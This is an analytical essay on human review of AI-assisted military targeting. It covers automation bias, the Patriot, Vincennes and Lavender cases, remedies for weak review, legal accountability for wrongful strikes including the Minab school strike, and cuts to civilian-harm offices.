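An officer who rejects good recommendations also does harm, because the missile launcher that the software correctly found may fire the next day. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. One explanation is that they expect a machine to be perfect, so they lose too much trust in it after seeing a single error.

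People are sometimes right to distrust an automated aid. According to the same article, an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can leave people worse off than no aid. Maven's reported 60% accuracy on tanks in 2024 would have been below that level, although researchers measure reliability in several ways, so the figures may not be comparable.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people more often trust AI too little than too much. The 45% figure is probably inflated, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and kept the answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about four in nine rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 524 of the easier rounds would have included advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge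 that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

In the best-known military example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported it was descending.

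### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews in Iraq made the opposite mistake. One battery shot down the British Tornado, and ten days later another shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two incidents killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Established practice also favoured the automatic settings.

The Tornado's crew died because Patriot classed their jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The soldiers thought it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British inquiry, they had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

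These soldiers had the authority to hold fire, but little time, independent information or knowledge of how the system failed. The Army had trained them to trust the system and given them little means of questioning it, so it would be unfair to put their decision down to a quirk of psychology.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most disputed case is Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They knew that a manual check of several hundred cases had found that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not militants.

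If these numbers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were marked by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch almost none of these mistakes unless many of the people wrongly marked were women. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,800 targets in a ten-hour shift.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check whether each target is lawful. But Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if a person had made the decision.

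Little of this has been independently confirmed. The military has acknowledged that Lavender exists and that analysts used it, but no outside body has published an audit of its error rate or of the time analysts spent. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post report, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept.

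That correction shifts the problem from analysts to their commanders. If commanders accept a 10% error rate as policy, an analyst who follows the rules perfectly will still pass on many of the errors, and better training for analysts cannot fix a threshold that commanders set too low.

### The revised American targeting doctrine

DoD's unpublished April 2026 targeting doctrine could change what people approve. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. Under the new doctrine, AI could start some steps itself under a person's supervision, according to Amoussou's summary of Bloomberg's June report. Military officials would still make the decisions on using force, and a DoD official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

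The official's statement and the change in doctrine are compatible. Suppose software notices the pickup truck, orders a drone to film it, matches it with an intelligence file and proposes a strike. A commander still approves the attack, but by then the case looks complete, and no person has asked whether the truck was worth investigating. People now supervise the early steps instead of approving them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, technology may end up driving human decisions, even with tight guardrails.

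The need for a working human check depends on which steps the AI is allowed to start. Asking for more pictures of a truck is harmless and may well save lives. Adding the truck to a strike list is riskier because an officer then has to find a reason to remove it.

### Remedies for weak review

Telling people about automation bias is the easiest remedy but probably the weakest. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk civilian systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it is hard to combat because its technical, psychological and social causes interact. The cadets' results suggest that fuller training might help. The Patriot case suggests that this training should include many examples of the system being wrong, with feedback, so that crews learn to recognize its mistakes.

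A forced delay gives people time to think. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which steps that made people reason for themselves reduced overtrust in AI. Such steps include thinking before the advice appears, or seeing it only on request. Yet in Holbrook's own study, participants committed to an answer before they heard from the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A delay is therefore most useful if the officer spends it getting new evidence, though a moving target may get away in the meantime.

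A second reviewer can help a lot if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose 25 of the day's 100 recommendations are false and one officer catches 70% of them, so an average of 7.5 get through. An independent colleague with the same skill would reduce this to about two. But if the colleague first hears what the officer decided, the second review may add little, since human advice influenced Tossell's cadets as much as a robot's did. And if the unit adds the second review without adding staff, each person has half as long for each review.

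A House bill would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is a good idea, but the outdated database behind the Minab school strike could itself have counted as a non-AI source. The check would work better if the law also required the second source to be recent and separate from the one the software used.

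The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show people the software's uncertainty. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6% when testing was unfinished, so they responded to information about quality. But in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and teams were no more accurate than when they saw only the answer and a confidence score.

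A confidence score can also be far too high, as the Air Force's missile-finding program showed. An officer would learn more from the software's verified error rate in that district over the past month. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* reviews research suggesting that false alarms usually damage trust less than misses do, so designers may prefer to flag too much. In a pharmacy an extra alarm takes a moment to check, but in targeting it adds another person or vehicle to the list.

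Planting errors can measure whether human review works. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of bags. A targeting unit could add five known false targets to each day's 100, then remove any that the officer approves before they reach a weapon. If the officer caught 70 of the 100 false targets planted over 20 days, the unit could estimate that about 30% of similar real errors were getting through. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. No public experiment appears to have tested planted errors with military targeting staff. Planted errors that look unlike real ones would also make the review seem more reliable than it is.

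The remaining option is to limit how many recommendations each officer reviews. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, a unit could allow each officer 32 recommendations a shift and add officers when it wants more targets. Some real targets would have to wait. But without a limit, every other remedy loses its effect as the queue grows, because officers need time to use a delay, a second opinion or an error rate on the screen. Directive 3000.09 sets no such limit.

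### Missile defence

Requiring human approval to fire at a fast missile can lead to more deaths than it prevents. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 24 kilometres away hits the ship 80 seconds later. If four arrive together and an officer needs 20 seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes as they hit. Automatic fire is the better choice in that case, provided that nearly everything flying at the ship that fast is a missile.

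Both Directive 3000.09 and the House bill make exceptions for this kind of defence. The directive's exception covers weapons that select only objects. That limit can still leave people at risk, because the software in a system built for air and missile defence, such as the Patriot, can mistake a jet with people inside for a missile.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias is strongest in the same conditions that make autonomy necessary. If that is right, last-minute approval protects poorly against both incoming missiles and mistakes, and people have to make the important decisions earlier. For example, a commander can close a block of airspace to friendly and civilian aircraft, turn on automatic fire only when an attack is likely, and turn it off afterwards. A setting that works for a lone ship under attack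 was poorly suited to Iraq in 2003, where the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

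## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision causes wrongful harm

Suppose software flags a vehicle at dusk as a truck carrying rockets. An analyst glances at the video and agrees, a commander approves a strike, and the missile kills a driver, two medics and two patients. The vehicle was an ambulance with a dirty red crescent on its roof. DoD's testers and the supplier knew the software did badly with vans in poor light, and an official approved it for use anyway.

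The law of war gives ambulances special protection, which they lose only if someone uses them to harm the enemy. Nobody should have attacked this one, but that doesn't mean anyone committed a crime.

| Who | Legal test | Proof needed | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Meant to attack an ambulance (war crime), or neglected a duty (military discipline) | What the analyst saw, knew and had time to check | An honest mistake under pressure to work fast |
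| Commander | Approved the attack with criminal intent, or failed to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | The warnings and reports that reached the commander | No subordinate committed a crime |
| Tester | Falsified results or neglected a duty | Raw test data to compare with the report | Missing a rare fault is not an offence |
| Official who approved fielding | Broke an approval rule or neglected a duty | The signed decision and any warnings attached | The rules let officials decide what risk is acceptable |
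| Supplier | Sold a defective product or deceived the government | Internal test results and what the company told DoD | Legal protections for military contractors |
| State | Its forces broke international law | A failure to take feasible precautions | No court with power to hear the case |

### The mental element of war crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. An analyst who saw the red crescent and recommended the strike anyway would meet that test, but one who mistook the ambulance for a rocket truck would not.

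The difficult case is an analyst who knew that many of the software's flags at dusk were wrong and did not bother to check. Lawyers call this recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but most lawyers think the Rome Statute requires more. The analyst could also argue in defence that the label on the screen was a reason to believe the vehicle was a truck.

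The US military can punish an analyst for ordinary carelessness, but it decides for itself whether to do so. Under US military law, a person commits dereliction of duty by neglecting a duty that they knew about or should have known about. In October 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. DoD found no war crime because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, DoD disciplined nobody.

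### Command responsibility

A commander who approves a strike can be guilty in the same way as the analyst. Commanders who let their forces commit crimes can also be held responsible under the doctrine of command responsibility. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

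This doctrine fits the ambulance case badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate. The analyst made an honest mistake, and software cannot commit a crime. The commander's own conduct is a better basis for blame. If the same software had caused four wrongful strikes at dusk and the commander kept approving its flags without further checks, approving a fifth would look reckless. But that argument works only if someone had investigated the first four and told the commander, which NSPM-11's accountability pillar does not require.

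### Testers, officials and suppliers

A tester who hid the results for vans could face punishment for making a false statement, but one who reported them honestly has done the job, even if nobody read the report. The official who approved fielding is easier to identify, because Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval for many autonomous weapons. But decision-support software may have no such approval. If the victims' families sued the official in an American court, a federal law would normally make the government the defendant instead, and the government has immunity from most claims over wartime combat.

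Suing the supplier is also difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected suppliers from design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The last condition gives suppliers a good reason to disclose failures like the one with vans.

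Victims of combat face a further barrier. Relatives of people killed when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. An appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), partly because it thought wartime forces and their suppliers owe no ordinary duty of care to the people those forces attack. How far this protects a contractor that ignored the military's instructions is more contested.

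The False Claims Act gives the government a stronger remedy against a supplier that knowingly lied to get paid, for example by inventing test results for ambulances. The government can recover three times its losses. That money goes to the government and sometimes to a whistleblower, so the Act deters fraud but does not compensate the families.

### State responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a claimant does not have to prove that any particular soldier was guilty. The families' government would need to show that the attackers broke a rule, most likely the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. The AI system's known trouble with vans at dusk would be strong evidence of a breach. A state that breaks the law owes reparation, which can include compensation.

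However, the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and families cannot bring one themselves. Iran sued the United States there over the airliner in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the deaths, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

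The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with some weapons it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible at all. His argument runs as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. A highly autonomous weapon learns and makes its own choices, so nobody can fully predict or control whom it attacks.
3. Its designers are not to blame for those choices if they warned users about the risk, much as parents are not to blame for what their children do after leaving their care.
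4. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the ambulance. The more freely the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
5. The weapon cannot take responsibility either, because punishment means nothing to a machine that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody is left, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

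Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than the software in the ambulance case. In that case, several people knew about the fault and each could have acted on it, so there were people to blame, although dividing the blame among them is hard. The gap he describes appears when everyone was careful and the weapon failed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

Critics can also question Sparrow's first step. If the brakes of a well-maintained army lorry fail and it kills a pedestrian, there may be nobody to blame, yet armies still use lorries. Sparrow's supporters can answer that a brake failure is an accident, while a weapon that selects and attacks an ambulance is doing what its makers built it to do, but to the wrong target.

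#### The commander accepts the risk

The simplest reply is that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argues more broadly that commanders and developers share responsibility because they set the limits within which the weapon acts.

This argument is convincing if the commander knew the error rate and could have used something else, but much less so if a superior ordered the weapon's use and nobody gave the commander the test results. It also leaves open how serious the wrong is. A commander who reasonably accepted a very small risk has done something less serious than one who deliberately attacked medics, even if the deaths are the same.

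#### Assigning responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior person could freely agree, before deployment, to answer for whatever the machine does. The HALO Act's "designated commander" would have a similar role, although the Act would impose it.

Agreeing in advance who will answer for harm avoids a search for someone to blame after a disaster, and might make the person who signs more careful. It could also produce a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The agreement is fair only if the person who signs can see the test results, restrict the weapon's use and refuse to deploy it.

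#### War torts

The law professor Rebecca Crootof focused on compensation rather than blame. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and strict liability means the victim need not prove fault. Her later article *War Torts* (2022) extended the idea to civilian harm caused by any weapon, in both lawful and unlawful acts of war.

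Under strict liability, the families in the ambulance case would have to prove that the missile killed their relatives and which state fired it, but not what the analyst was thinking. Strict liability would also give armies a reason to buy safer systems. If a state owed $200,000 for each civilian death and its software caused 100 deaths a year, an update that halved the deaths would save $10 million a year.

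A rich state might treat such payments as a cost of war. Compensation also does not express the condemnation that a deliberate crime deserves, so Crootof would keep war crimes trials alongside it. The biggest obstacle is political, since states would have to create the system and agree to pay.

The United States can make condolence payments, but victims have no right to them. According to Lawfare, the country made some amends for war damage for decades but has retreated from that practice since early 2025.

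### The records an investigation needs

Every legal route to accountability depends on evidence, and much of the evidence about an AI-assisted strike will exist only if someone designed the system to keep it.

| Record | What it could show about the ambulance |
|---|---|
| The original video and other inputs | Whether the red crescent was visible |
| Model version and settings | Whether this was the version that testers had tried |
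| The recommendation as it appeared on screen | Whether the analyst saw a warning or a low confidence score |
| The reviewer, the time taken and the files opened | Whether anyone really checked the flag |
| Test reports and the approval decision | Who knew about vans at dusk |
| Evidence collected after the strike | Who died, and whether anyone was using the vehicle to fight |

Investigators should compare the logs with those from other cases. If the analyst took 12 seconds and colleagues usually took five minutes, the analyst should have to explain the difference. If the whole unit averaged 14 seconds, rushed approval was normal practice, and investigators should ask who set the workload.

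Engineers should also be able to run the same version of the model on the saved video, then on footage of other ambulances at dusk. That could show whether the error is repeatable or a one-off. They can't do this if the supplier has replaced the model and nobody kept a copy. A language model may give a different answer each time, so the system should also save the original answer.

Secrecy limits who can see these records. The US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, and judges sometimes dismiss cases that cannot continue without it. Investigators with security clearances can read the files, but they should not report to the commander whose decision they are judging. They could publish the cause of the error without revealing how well the sensor works. The incident repository proposed in the Senate would preserve some of this evidence, but mainly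 for use inside DoD.

### The Minab school strike

The strike on the school in Minab raised these questions. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reported that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and considered it the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission wrote that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Human Rights Watch had made a similar criticism in March in *Iran* (2026), based on reports that the targeting data was out of date.

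According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission rejected the possibility that missiles aimed at the neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident. The strike could still have been a mistake, because a crew can aim at a building and hit it precisely while wrongly believing that it is a naval base. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also much lower than a criminal court's. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so a trial there is unlikely.

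The official American account has changed several times. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, then promised to accept the results of DoD's investigation. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made". The UN mission asked for information and a meeting but got no reply.

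Investigators outside Central Command sent it their findings in April. KEYT reported that an official told CNN the delay since then came from the need to examine failures going back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that DoD would withhold them until after the November midterm elections. It is unconfirmed whether the findings have since been released.

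#### What is known about the role of AI

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that DoD relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, but this does not establish that Maven chose the school.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American forces hit the school | UN mission; DoD's preliminary inquiry, according to officials | Found by the UN; the inquiry is unpublished |
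| Central Command used old coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency | A person familiar with the preliminary inquiry, cited by WRTV | Reported finding |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's sources | Alleged |
| Overreliance on Maven contributed | Bloomberg's account of the inquiry | Reported finding, disputed by former officers |
| Officials ignored alerts about old intelligence | Three CNN sources, relayed by The New Arab | Alleged |

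Maven's logs could probably settle the last three claims by showing what it recommended, which alerts appeared and who dismissed them. The UN mission's main criticism would still apply regardless of what the logs showed, because the duty to verify a target is the same whether it came from a software tip or an entry in an old database.

Responsibility for the Minab strike is spread across years and organisations. Someone left the database uncorrected, someone built systems that did not share an analyst's note, and someone approved the strike. The alleged decision to ignore alerts would be the best starting point for individual discipline, since it involves a known warning. Public reports do not name anyone DoD has charged or disciplined.

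### Cuts to the offices that prevent and investigate civilian harm

DoD began building an organisation to handle such cases long before the war. Its 2022 action plan contained 133 steps, including training, a shared database and specialist staff in the regional commands. Before an attack, these staff were to map where civilians lived, and afterwards they were to help find out what went wrong, according to ProPublica.

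The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Progress was already uneven because the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each step until December 2024. Then the secretary of the Army and the acting policy chief proposed eliminating or shrinking the programme, and much of it stopped.

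| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Central Command | 16 (10 by another count) | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Civilian harm office at Joint Special Operations Command | In place | Eliminated |
| Shared database | Due on 1 October 2025 | Funding ended |

The staff totals come from Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which republished a ProPublica investigation. The centre's figures come from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). A letter from 11 senators, published by Senator Luján's office (2026), reports the loss of the special operations office.

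Hegseth asked the commanders in early 2025 how far to cut. Nine chose the mildest option, a 65% cut in staff, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The memo makes it hard for DoD's leaders to argue that nobody foresaw the danger, though it does not prove that the cuts caused the Minab strike.

It is also unclear who formally decided on the cuts. The DoD Inspector General reported that, as of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on the 2025 proposals, although offices had already lost their money and staff. The inspector general concluded that DoD might be breaking its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have and follow. The under secretary for policy rejected the inspector general's recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law. The inspector general can keep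 the recommendation open but cannot force anyone to carry it out.

Having lost investigators, DoD cannot confirm or reject many reports of civilian casualties. In May, Cooper knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. Airwars' count includes reports that DoD might reject after investigation. Officials told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff could not investigate Minab.

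The centre has meanwhile developed an AI assistant that cut the time for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. Faster assessments could help a small team warn commanders about a nearby school. But the reported result covers only speed, so it is not evidence that the assistant would have identified one.

DoD may restore part of the programme. In April 2026 its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed 70 full-time posts, about 35% of the earlier total, to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. The plan was still a proposal in late August. In September the United States did not attend a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

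### Watchlists and surveillance

People harmed by a watchlist or a surveillance program usually survive and can complain, but they may not know what caused the harm. An airline might refuse to let someone board without explaining that software had matched their face or name to a suspect's.

Inspectors general can help because they can read secret files without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the supporting files for 25 FBI applications for national security surveillance and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of them. A similar audit could compare an AI system's flags with the evidence behind them. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and they depend on political protection. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including DoD's. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the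 dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Courts can order an agency to correct its records. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, sued after police detained her at San Francisco airport in 2005. In 2014, after eight years of litigation, a judge found that an FBI agent had put her on the no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly, which the government had resisted disclosing. No AI was involved, but a wrong match by software would be at least as hard for an outsider to discover.

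Many lawsuits over surveillance end before a judge considers whether it was lawful. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications, since the surveillance was secret. Agencies could reduce this problem by telling people they were mistakenly flagged once disclosure no longer endangers an investigation.

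A British case shows that a court can also enforce a duty to check for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, did not have to prove that the software had misidentified him. The court could enforce this duty because British equality law already required public bodies to consider possible discrimination.

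Legislatures can create duties of that kind, demand secret records and withhold money. In 2024 Congress tightened the approval rules for FBI searches of Americans' communications after reviews found repeated misuse. Foreigners abroad have much less protection, since they cannot vote for Congress and often have no American constitutional rights to enforce. If an agency flags one of them by mistake, its own staff may be the only people who ever review the flag.
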